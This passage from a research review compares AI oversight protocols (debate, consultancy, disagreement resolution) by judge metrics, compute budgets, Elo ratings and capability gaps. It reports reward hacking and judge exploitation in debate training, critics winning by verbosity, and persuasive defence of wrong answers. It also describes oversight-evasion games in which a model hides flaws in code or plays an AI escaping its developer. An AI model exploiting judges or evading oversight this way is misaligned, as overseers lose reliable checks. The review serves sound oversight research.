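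Kenton and colleagues also chose MCC because it falls under two kinds of manipulation that can arise in debate training. The proposer can learn to get wrong answers accepted, and the critic can learn to get correct answers rejected. The researchers therefore defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

Macro-F1 and MCC still depend partly on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. If the careful judge in the table kept the same error rates but half of the answers were incorrect, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.84 and its MCC from 0.54 to 0.69, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 84%. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends this last measure for choosing judges. It criticizes statistics of agreement between raters because they can drop towards zero when one kind of case is rare, even if the judge handles those cases well.

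The mix of correct and incorrect answers also changes as the model improves during training. In the 2026 training runs, accuracy rose from about two thirds to about three quarters. For a judge with the error rates in the example, that change alone would lower the MCC by only about 0.03. Any larger fall would mean the judge was making more mistakes.

These measures are more closely related to the ASD than they look. If a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the Brier version of the ASD is twice the gap between the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers the judge accepts. Balanced accuracy is then 50% plus half of that gap. The two approaches still differ in the source of the incorrect answers. The ASD uses lies that a model tells on instruction, while the other studies use a model's own mistakes, which probably occur on harder questions, so a judge could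 be good at catching one kind and bad at catching the other.

### Which code is public, and who uses it?

Khan and colleagues released the code for their 2024 experiment as ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*. It uses QuALITY to run direct questioning, consultancy, debate, debate with questions from the judge, and a setup in which the judge has read the story. It can also run tournaments to calculate debaters' Elo ratings, and it has a web interface for trials with people. The researchers published 6,476 human judgements along with it. Someone else later used the code to run 40 questions through these protocols with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, which took about four hours and cost around $60.

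This code could supply part of what the ASD requires, since it already runs separate consultancies for the correct and incorrect answers. But its standard output records the judge's chosen answer, not a probability, so a user would have to add the probability to compute the full score. The examples in its instructions still use GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, which suggests that the code is mainly meant for reproducing the 2024 results, although the project welcomes contributions. A new study would need to connect it to current models.

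Samuel Arnesen's *nyu-debate-modeling*, from the New York University group that trained models to debate, has stayed in use longer. Elasky and colleagues started from his code for their 2026 experiments and extended it substantially, from debates about stories to proposer-critic debates about programs and grid puzzles. Their work shows that a library can be reused for a different protocol and different tasks, but they adapted the code themselves.

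*Synthetic scalable oversight* offers a different kind of public code, AgoraForge, for training tiny models in artificial environments that stand in for real oversight problems. It could make training experiments much cheaper, but these models are very different from language models. *FindTheFlaws* supplies questions and annotated errors rather than software. Its creators intended them for debate, critique and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model must write solutions that a weaker one can check. SOlib could use such material once each problem had both a correct and an incorrect solution.

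The main later comparisons have not adopted the 2025 benchmark. Recchia and colleagues mention a 2025 paper that criticizes assigned consultancy and proposes a measure of truth-telling, but they judged their protocols by whether people did better than they would have by deferring to the AI. Elasky and colleagues built on Arnesen's code but chose macro-F1 as their measure, while Kenton and colleagues chose MCC.

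In 2026, Jiang and colleagues still used judge accuracy to evaluate a protocol called disagreement resolution, in which two models look for the exact point on which they disagree and each may adopt the other's answer. On difficult expert-level questions, their judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate. The researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both protocols are vulnerable to a dishonest model. Researchers could use the ASD to test that assumption by having one model defend a false answer while pretending to cooperate. If it persuaded the other model, the judge would see them agree and have little reason to question the answer.

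Researchers could make their results comparable without all adopting SOlib if they published, for every run, the judge's probability, the answer the agent defended and whether that answer was correct. Anyone could then calculate accuracy, macro-F1 and MCC from the same file. If the file included a run for each answer to every question, they could also calculate the ASD.

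## How do compute, turns and argument length distort a comparison?

Two protocols can share a judge, a set of questions and a score, and still differ in how much work goes into each verdict. If debate wins, the cause may be the opponent's objections, or it may just be that debate used more text or had more tries. An experimenter who wants to rule this out has at least four budgets to control:

- **Words generated:** everything the strong models write, including drafts that the judge never sees.
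- **Words read:** the text that reaches the judge.
- **Turns:** the number of speeches.
- **Independent attempts:** the number of times a model starts on the question afresh, without seeing earlier work on it.

### Eight times the words

Suppose two debaters each speak for three rounds, with 150 words per turn. Each debater writes four drafts of every speech and submits the most persuasive one (best-of-four sampling). Together, the debaters generate 2 × 3 × 150 × 4 = 3,600 words, of which the judge reads 900. A consultant with the same word limit and no extra drafts generates 450 words in three turns, and the judge reads them all.

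These limits come from the main 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who describe best-of-four sampling only for the debaters. The totals exclude the private reasoning that both roles wrote before each speech and the judge's questions to the consultant.

The table shows what happens to each budget when an experimenter tries to give consultancy the same resources.

| Set-up | Words generated | Words read | Speeches | Independent attempts |
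|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with four drafts per speech | 3,600 | 900 | 6 | 8 |
| One consultant | 450 | 450 | 3 | 1 |
| One consultant, 300 words per turn | 900 | 900 | 3 | 1 |
| One consultant, six turns | 900 | 900 | 6 | 1 |
| One consultant, eight drafts per speech | 3,600 | 450 | 3 | 8 |
| Two consultants | 900 | 900 | 6 | 2 |
| Two consultants, four drafts per speech | 3,600 | 900 | 6 | 8 |

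The debate generates eight times as many words as the consultancy but gives the judge only twice as many to read, so no single change equalizes both totals. Longer speeches, more turns and a second consultant all increase both totals in the same proportion, while extra drafts increase only the words generated. Doubling the consultant's word limit, as Michael and colleagues did in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, therefore equalizes the number of words read but not the number generated.

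The last row combines two changes and matches the debate on all four counts. But if the two consultants defend opposite answers and the judge reads both, this control is a debate in which neither side can reply to the other. Comparing it with the full debate would measure only what the replies add.

Even then, compute use would differ, because models also use compute to read. Before its second speech, a debater reads 300 words of earlier argument, and before its third it reads 600. Before the same speeches, a consultant reads only 150 and 300 words of its own earlier argument, plus the judge's questions.

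### Which settings mattered in 2024?

Kenton and colleagues tested several of these settings with ablations, experiments that change one part of a set-up and keep the rest fixed. Cutting debate and consultancy from three rounds to one had no significant effect on judge accuracy. Accuracy also did not fall substantially when they reduced the debaters' drafts from four to one. The extra drafts seem to have made debaters more persuasive without making judges more accurate.

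Debate's win over consultancy in that study is therefore unlikely to come from the extra drafts. The result for rounds also makes the extra reading a less likely cause. A one-round debate gives the judge 300 words and a three-round consultancy gives 450, so if debate is about as good with one round as with three, it should still beat consultancy with less text. This inference rests on two null results, though, and several small differences could add up to one that matters.

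The result for drafts also depends on how the researchers chose among them. Khan and colleagues compared the probabilities that a judge model gave to each draft when the draft was paired with a dummy argument. Kenton and colleagues had no access to those probabilities, so they let the debater model choose. They concluded that their version of the method was unhelpful, but better selection might have helped. They saw the result as a mildly bad sign for using debate in training, since choosing the most persuasive draft is a rough substitute for training a model to persuade.

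Speaking order made no significant difference either. When debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the second debater could answer the first's final speech without getting a reply, which might have been an unfair advantage.

The judge's reasoning also uses compute, so a comparison can be unfair if judges reason at length under one protocol but not another. Asking judges to reason before answering did not help in the 2024 experiment, so too little reasoning by judges probably didn't limit debate's performance.

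Longer prompts can also worsen a weak judge's performance. Gemma 7B failed to give usable answers in debates on three of the tasks when its instructions included six worked examples. The researchers suspect that the prompts were too long for it. A judge's score on long debates may therefore partly measure how well it processes long text.

### Does it matter which answer comes first?

Model judges often have a position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Suppose a judge can decide 60 of 100 debates correctly from the arguments and picks the first answer in the other 40. It scores 100% if the correct answer always comes first, but about 80% if the order is random, the same as if it had guessed in those 40 debates.

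A fixed order can therefore favour whichever protocol makes the judge more biased, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate often did. They also learned from Khan and colleagues that the earlier team had always put the correct answer first in runs with only one order. Khan and colleagues recommended judging each question in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues found that this did not significantly change average accuracy compared with a random order and only slightly reduced variation, so they concluded that a random order is enough.

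Random order prevents a biased judge from getting an inflated score, but it doesn't make the judge less biased. If the bias is strong enough to override good arguments, the judge's accuracy still falls, and it falls more in debate than in the other protocols.

### What did the second consultant show?

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage came from having a second speaker. As a control, they had two consultants independently solve the same programming problem and defend their own solutions. The judge gave a verdict on each solution.

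The main text reports that doubling consultancy "does not close the gap to debate", then gives two differences, +0.021 and −0.056. The appendix shows that these are the differences in macro-F1 between two consultants and one, though a reader could easily take them for the gaps between two consultants and debate.

| Strong model | Judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
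| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 (p = 0.24) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 (p = 0.003) |

Elsewhere in the study, debate with the larger models scored 0.833, about 0.12 higher than two consultants. The 95% confidence interval for the second consultant's effect runs from −0.015 to +0.056, and even a gain of 0.056 would leave debate well ahead. The conclusion therefore holds for these models with the original judge prompt. With a simpler prompt, debate led one consultant by only 0.073, and a gain of 0.056 from a second consultant would close most of that gap. Repeating the control with the simpler prompt would make the conclusion more secure.

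The conclusion doesn't apply to the smaller models, because debate had no lead over one consultant (the difference was −0.002). For these models, the control shows that a second consultant can make a weak judge worse, and even this depends on the measure. Macro-F1 fell significantly, but accuracy fell by only 0.024, which was not significant (p = 0.087). The score for two consultants also covers twice as many verdicts, including verdicts on solutions that the single consultant never wrote.

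The control doesn't match debate on every budget either. Two consultants make two attempts at the problem, whereas the critic in debate checks the proposer's solution instead of writing its own. Consultancy therefore gets more attempts, which makes its failure to catch up with debate when using the larger models more convincing. Debate without rebuttals also scored 0.846 with these models, although it gave the judge fewer speeches than consultancy did, so more text is unlikely to explain debate's success in this case.

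The researchers call the two-consultant test preliminary. They did not run it on the grid puzzles, where debate also helped.

### When the critic could write as much as it liked

Argument length is a bigger problem when models train against the judge. Many model judges favour longer arguments regardless of quality, which is called verbosity bias. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both solver and critic, and the critic earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from.

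The researchers then tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the critic's instructions and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits stabilised training, and the runs reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic's writing became more aggressive, with bold text and emphatic language, and the critic occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy didn't fall. The researchers didn't test higher limits, so it's unclear how much longer a critique could be before the judge starts deferring to the critic.

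The limits may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error in 150 words clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues would prefer a method that allows longer explanations without letting the critic win by length. They believe that debate training with current models leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless something restricts the players.

A word limit is therefore part of the protocol being tested, and the choice of limit can decide the result. Researchers using unlimited critiques might have found that debate training fails, which would have been true for that version but not for the one with a 150-word limit.

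Since the researchers adjusted debate until it worked, a fair comparison should also try to improve the single-player baseline. In one attempt to do this, they had the solver write numbered, length-capped steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then declined faster. This suggests that shorter text alone doesn't explain debate's benefit, although the caps applied to individual steps and not to the whole solution.

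The amount of checking a judge does can also drop sharply during training, even if the experimenter keeps the same judge and instructions. In the baseline without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as training went on.

Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak, because only half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players. Stopping both runs early, after the same number of steps, could have favoured the baseline.

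### Is a discussion better than a vote?

Research on multi-agent debate, which differs from debate used for oversight, gives the clearest evidence that gains from extra attempts can be mistaken for a benefit of argument. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a majority vote. There is no weaker judge, and no model has to defend an assigned side. The method is meant to improve the models' answers, not to help someone else check them.

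Taking a majority vote can improve accuracy a lot, even when no answer influences another. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The majority of five answers is then correct 68% of the time, and the majority of nine is correct 73% of the time. Real models repeat many of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but a fair test still has to compare discussion with a vote.

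Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, with five agents on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for the two main models, using the debate format with the best average for each model.

| Model | One answer | Best debate format | Vote on the initial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting won even though it used fewer answers. It needed only the initial five, while each debate started with five and then added revisions.

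Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats the others' answers as votes. Suppose an agent's belief is like a bag with three tickets for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds one ticket for each. On average, three of the five new tickets are for the correct answer, which makes six out of ten, still 60%. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, discussion can move an agent towards or away from the truth, but it doesn't, on average, improve the agent's chance of being right.

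The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. If agents found correct reasoning more convincing, they would add tickets for the correct answer more often, and discussion would help. Choi and colleagues improved on ordinary multi-agent debate by giving correct answers more influence. So the martingale explains why discussion can fail, but it doesn't prove that good arguments are useless.

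The largest recent test also found no advantage for discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round discussion among three agents, which produces nine responses, with a vote on nine independent answers. It tested 23 small open models on the same problems under both methods. Across four tasks, average accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for discussion and 84.8% for the vote. Discussion was significantly worse than the vote on commonsense questions and about equal on the rest.

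The experiment also shows that matching one budget can leave others unequal. Discussion generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as voting. But because agents had to read each other's work in every round, it processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

Ferreira and colleagues found that some discussions had grown longer than the models could take in, and the software gave no warning. Discussion appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before they fixed this, and about equal afterwards. Experimenters who run long debates before a small judge should check for the same fault.

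Other recent studies mostly agree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found only a small average advantage for debate over voting, because many of debate's wins and losses cancelled out. It also notes that several well-known papers on multi-agent debate did not control for compute. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), adding agents brought gains like those from extra samples, but adding rounds before the vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a question-answering dataset.

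There are exceptions. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports that debate beat a vote at inferring attributes that a description implies but doesn't state. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, debate between two agents over five rounds was right 87.9% of the time, and the vote 86.7%. With three to five agents and two rounds, debate scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so its lead depended on how the experimenters divided the calls. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) tests a version of debate that adds a memory of past problems and weights answers by confidence. It also reports higher average accuracy than a nine-answer vote on three models. The vote improved as it grew from three answers to six to nine, so a comparison with only three would have exaggerated debate's lead.

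These results don't show whether debate helps a weaker judge. Voting works when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a strong model gives the same wrong answer every time, whether from error or deception, a vote among nine copies will select it. Debate before a judge is meant for this case, because an opponent has a reason to attack the answer. Voting also can't supply facts from a document that the judge hasn't seen.

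The need to match attempts still applies. Direct questioning usually gives the judge one try, while a debate uses many calls to a stronger model. A stricter baseline would let the judge answer several times and take a vote. If that closed the gap on questions where nothing is hidden, the debate would have used more compute than necessary to get the benefit of repeated attempts.

### Should the budgets be equal at all?

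One objection to this matching is that some inequality is part of what a protocol offers. In the ferry example, the second debater uses extra words to quote the footnote, and objections like this are the reason to hold a debate. A consultant defending "yes" could have the same number of extra words and use them all to describe the passenger totals. The judge would then read equal amounts of text under both protocols but might see the objection only in the debate. Removing the opponent's words to make the word counts match would remove what is being tested.

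The budgets also differ in cost. When the judge is a person, a few thousand discarded words from a model may cost almost nothing compared with ten minutes of the judge's time. Requiring every protocol to generate the same number of words could then rule out the one that makes the best use of that time.

This is a good argument against treating any one form of matching as the only fair test, but it doesn't justify ignoring cost. If debate is allowed to use more resources, its users need to know what each extra point of accuracy costs and whether a simpler method could achieve the same gain for the same money. Experimenters can show this by running each protocol at several budgets and plotting accuracy against cost. A protocol that is more accurate at every cost is the better choice, but if the lines cross, the choice depends on the budget.

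The plot also depends on which resource matters to the user. The town council might count the words its clerk has to read, while a developer training a model might count every token processed. Debate with four drafts per speech looks the same as debate with one draft on the council's plot, but the developer's plot shows about four times as much generated text.

In Ferreira and colleagues' test of discussion rounds, teams of mixed models scored 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, then stayed about level through five. Two rounds gave nearly all the benefit of discussion, so a comparison at five would have overstated the compute it needs.

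Plots like this take more experiments, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues already needed about 5 million model calls. But some of the points take little extra compute. A three-round debate contains a one-round and a two-round debate, so an experimenter can stop the transcript after each round and ask a fresh copy of the judge for a verdict, without having the debaters write anything new.

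## What changes as debaters and judges become stronger?

More persuasive debaters made judges noticeably more accurate on the QuALITY stories, but the effect was weaker and less consistent on other tasks. Stronger judges also seem to benefit more from a debate, until they are strong enough to answer the questions without one. These trends matter because models keep improving, and a protocol that works only with current models won't be useful for long.

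### How Elo ratings measure persuasion

Researchers usually measure a debater's skill by how often it wins, which they can count without knowing the correct answers. An Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, turns wins and losses into a single number. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and A's chance of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set one of their models, Claude 2.1, to zero. The 400 in the formula is also a convention. Kenton and colleagues print their 2024 formula with 500 instead, under which a 400-point lead gives 86%, so points from the two studies are not directly comparable.

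How often a debater wins depends on which answers it has to defend. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of models swap sides, and averaged the results to calculate an overall rating. They also treated each model as two players, one arguing for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct. The gap between the two players' ratings shows how much the model gains from defending correct answers.

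When a model debates a copy of itself, the same formula predicts judge accuracy from the gap. If the model's rating is 200 points higher when it defends correct answers than when it defends incorrect ones, the judge should be right about 76% of the time. If both ratings then rose by 100 points, the model would beat more opponents, but judge accuracy in debates between its copies would stay the same. More persuasive debaters help the judge only if they improve more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones.

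The debater's own beliefs also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) rates models separately when they argue for and against their initial view, and reports that they are more persuasive when they argue for it. A capable model's initial view is usually correct, so debaters may appear more persuasive when arguing for the truth partly because they already believe it. If so, this effect would favour the wrong answer on questions the model gets wrong, where oversight is most needed.

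### Do more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate?

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts a debater could choose from and whether it revised its arguments after criticism. The debaters played a tournament on 291 questions from QuALITY, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then ran debates between copies of the same model on a separate set of QuALITY questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

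Consultancy showed the opposite trend. When consultants could choose from more drafts, they won more often, but those defending wrong answers gained the most, and judge accuracy fell.

Some of this fall follows from arithmetic, because assigned consultants who become more persuasive on both sides must eventually make the judge less accurate. If a consultant always won, the judge would be right only 50% of the time. With a consultant win rate of 60%, judge accuracy can be at most 90%, and with a win rate of 80%, at most 70%. Debate between two copies of a model has no such limit, because one copy's win is the other's loss, so their average win rate is always 50%, however persuasive they become.

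Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on their nine tasks. They compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with either one draft or the best of four. Each side made only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged a sample of 512 debates.

All five debaters did better when they defended the correct answer. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, and the advantage of defending the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with skill. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on what debaters tell them when they can't see the source. They conclude that the effect of skill was relatively small and that the QuALITY result may not generalise well.

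However, this is a fairly weak test. Five debaters make ten pairs, so 512 debates would give each pair about 51, even before dividing them by type of task. The judge was at least as capable as every debater, so most of these debates did not have a weak judge. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave somewhat similar results as judge, but it rated Gemma 7B relatively higher. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because of a bias toward text from their own family of models. With only five debaters, one distorted rating can change the trend.

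### A trend that is partly built in

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wanted a measure of skill that also works for protocols without an opponent. Their expected agent score averages an agent's scores for arguing for the true answer and for the false one, weighted by how often it would choose each side. They compared this measure with the agent score difference for their five agents on GSM8K.

In all four versions of debate and in the single-argument protocol, agents with a higher expected score also had a larger agent score difference. The four versions of consultancy had no significant trend, with two positive slopes and two negative ones. The researchers took these results as a sign that debate would keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

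The debate result is less informative than it looks because, in a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, both measures depend only on the judge's probability for the true answer. With logarithmic scores and β = 1, raising that probability from 60% to 80% raises the agent score difference from 0.41 to 1.39 and the expected agent score from −0.67 to −0.50. As long as the judge thinks the true answer is more likely than the false one, the two measures rise and fall together. The reported Brier scores behave the same way.

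The judge usually favoured the true answer in these debates, so the two simultaneous versions were likely to show a positive trend anyway. The versions in which debaters take turns could have shown a different trend, but each trend comes from only five agents. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of a likely positive trend because their ratings came from debates against other models, and a model can become better at beating others without becoming relatively better at defending the truth.

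An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also gives reason for caution about extending the trend to stronger models. Arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the researchers suggest that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. But participants were talking to a persuader, not judging a debate, so the result is closer to the one for consultants. It doesn't show whether an equally persuasive opponent would restore the advantage of arguing for the truth.

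### Predicting oversight from the capability gap

The experiments above vary the debaters and mostly keep the judge fixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) varies both and fits a model that predicts how often oversight succeeds at a given capability gap. It describes oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Each language model gets a separate Elo rating for each role.

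The researchers then related these ratings to general capability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating in one role of a game is

E(*g*) = E₁ + α[max(0, *g* − *g*₁) − max(0, *g* − *g*₂)]

Below a general capability of *g*₁, the model is too weak to play properly and its rating in the game stays at E₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points to that rating. Above *g*₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, so its rating stops rising. Models showed all three phases in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the four oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide whether the data justified including each flat section.

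In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In the code game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In the wargame, a third model narrates a story about an AI trying to escape from its developer. The success rates below are for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

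| Game | Guard's rating as general capability rises | Houdini's rating as general capability rises | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

These rates are estimates for a chain of games, not results from single matches. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' probabilities of success and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall probability.

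Whether extra oversight steps help depends on which side the game favours. Suppose every point of general capability adds one point in both roles, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Against a target 400 points more capable, that advantage disappears and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard has a 200-point advantage in each game and wins each 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, overseeing the target directly would succeed 9% of the time, and two-step oversight 6%.

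The 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers tested. Their models, all from early 2025 or before, had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points. The estimates therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that the lines don't flatten. They also treat the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail.

### Can different games rank protocols?

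The table seems to put debate far ahead of the other games, but most of its lead comes from guessing. A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. A simple correction for guessing is

(success − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives debate, where chance is 50%, a score of 3.4%. The other games' scores barely change, so debate falls from first place to last. The correction is crude, because guessing correctly at every step of a chain is harder than guessing once, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the rules for winning.

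The games also require different skills. In the code game, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked, not because their flaws were harder to find. In the wargame, the narrator model decides whether the AI escaped, so the result partly depends on how that model tells stories. A low score could come from a difficult task or an unusual rule as easily as from a weak form of oversight.

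Engels and colleagues set out to learn how oversight changes with capability, not to rank protocols. For that question, the slopes within each game are more useful than the success rates. Their method could compare protocols if researchers ran debate, consultancy and critique on the same questions with the same models. The protocol with the higher curve at a given gap would be the better one at that gap.

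The debate results of Engels and colleagues also conflict with those of Khan and colleagues. A flat rating for debaters means that judges were about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones, and Engels and colleagues found this even on QuALITY, where Khan and colleagues had found a clear rise. But they used only 20 questions from each dataset, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They see the flat rating as promising because more capable debaters didn't deceive the judge more often. It may simply mean that when both debaters improve together, one gets better at rebutting the other's more convincing lies.

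### When is a judge too weak or too strong for debate?

To benefit from a debate, a judge needs some ability, but a very able judge needs the debate less. Suppose the judges in the ferry example have the whole report. When a debater quotes the footnote, a judge who can't follow why the counting rule matters will gain nothing, and one who would have read to the end anyway doesn't need the quotation.

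The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues fit this pattern. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped neither their weakest judge nor the one as strong as the debaters. The judge's ability relative to the debaters' also matters. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The rising Guard rating in the debate game shows that stronger judges reach more correct verdicts, but they would probably also answer more questions correctly without a debate. Engels and colleagues had no direct questioning baseline, so their results don't measure how much a judge gains from debate.

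Jiang and colleagues prove that no set of consultation rules is guaranteed to help a judge unless at least one consultant is more capable than the judge. Their proof uses an extreme case in which two consultants, each no more accurate than a coin flip, agree on whatever one of them said first, and the judge accepts their answer. The judge is then right about half the time, so any judge who does better than that alone becomes less accurate by consulting them.

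### Settling the disagreement before it reaches the judge

For a judge at the weak end, Jiang and colleagues propose having the strong models resolve the dispute themselves. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, borrows from human mediation:

1. Two consultants answer the question independently. The protocol continues if their answers differ.
2. Each consultant reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step of reasoning on which the disagreement depends.
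3. Each one reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or reach a limit of five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and rules.

In the ferry example, one consultant answers yes because of the totals and the other answers no because of the footnote. The crux is whether the new counting rule added enough passengers to reverse the comparison. Once they work out that the rule added 6,000 passengers, the first consultant can switch to no, whereas in a debate it would have to keep defending yes.

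The consultants can also persuade each other of the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The protocol beats debate only if the consultants agree on the truth often enough to outweigh these cases.

### What does the theorem require?

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough and both consultants are "reasonably calibrated". They assume that the consultants are honest and competent, that the judge almost always accepts an agreed answer, and that the weakest judge picks at random when the consultants disagree. A debate always ends in disagreement, so the weakest judge is right about half the time. In disagreement resolution, the same judge is right about as often as the consultants agree on the correct answer.

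The proof then needs a lower limit on how often that happens. It uses a calibration score β, the average squared difference between a consultant's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A consultant that gives the answer it thinks more likely is at least 50% confident in it. Each mistake therefore contributes at least 0.25 before averaging, so its error rate is at most 4β. The chance that either of two consultants is wrong is at most 8β, which gives

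judge accuracy ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − 8β)

where ε is the small chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer.

The published version of this step mistakenly defines β using the consultant's confidence in the true answer, so a consultant that is certain of the wrong answer and gives it would get a perfect score. The proof works if β uses the consultant's confidence in its own answer, which is how the researchers measured it in their experiments.

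Even after this repair, the condition is stricter than "reasonably calibrated" suggests. The limit exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625. A consultant that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its β is 0.21, so the formula provides no guarantee. In practice, the theorem requires consultants that are nearly always right by the end of the discussion.

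The consultants in the experiments did not meet this condition. Averaged over all their moves, their β scores were between 0.24 and 0.27, about what they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence. The scale used counted "high" confidence as 75%, so even a consultant that was always right would score 0.0625, which is too high to meet the condition. The protocol can still do better than the theorem guarantees, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

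### What happened on expert-level questions?

Jiang and colleagues used three sets of very difficult multiple-choice questions: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which two consultants disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the consultants. The table gives average accuracy over the three datasets and both judges. "Two consultants" means that the judge read arguments from both models, with no exchange between them.

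| Consultants | Judge alone | Better consultant alone | Two consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset, judge and consultants, and 8 of those wins were statistically significant. Every protocol's large lead over the judge alone is misleading, because the judge alone chose from all the options, whereas the consultants narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them correct. Picking one of those two at random would score 50%, about the same as debate.

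The other baselines are harder to beat. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, reading two independent arguments worked better than disagreement resolution, and trusting Claude every time would have worked better still. Disagreement resolution beat the better consultant alone only with the other pair. But an overseer wouldn't necessarily know which consultant was better, so the researchers also tested samples in which each was right about half the time.

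On these balanced samples, disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. It scored between 60% and 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, where always trusting the same consultant would give about 50%. This is the best evidence that the exchange itself helped find the truth.

On Humanity's Last Exam, however, GPT-4o and Claude reached only 34% to 36%. One of the two models started with the right answer, but they usually abandoned it. Debate was also unreliable on this dataset. In the original samples, judges were right in only 33% to 44% of debates, which is worse than the random choice that the theorem assumes for the weakest judge.

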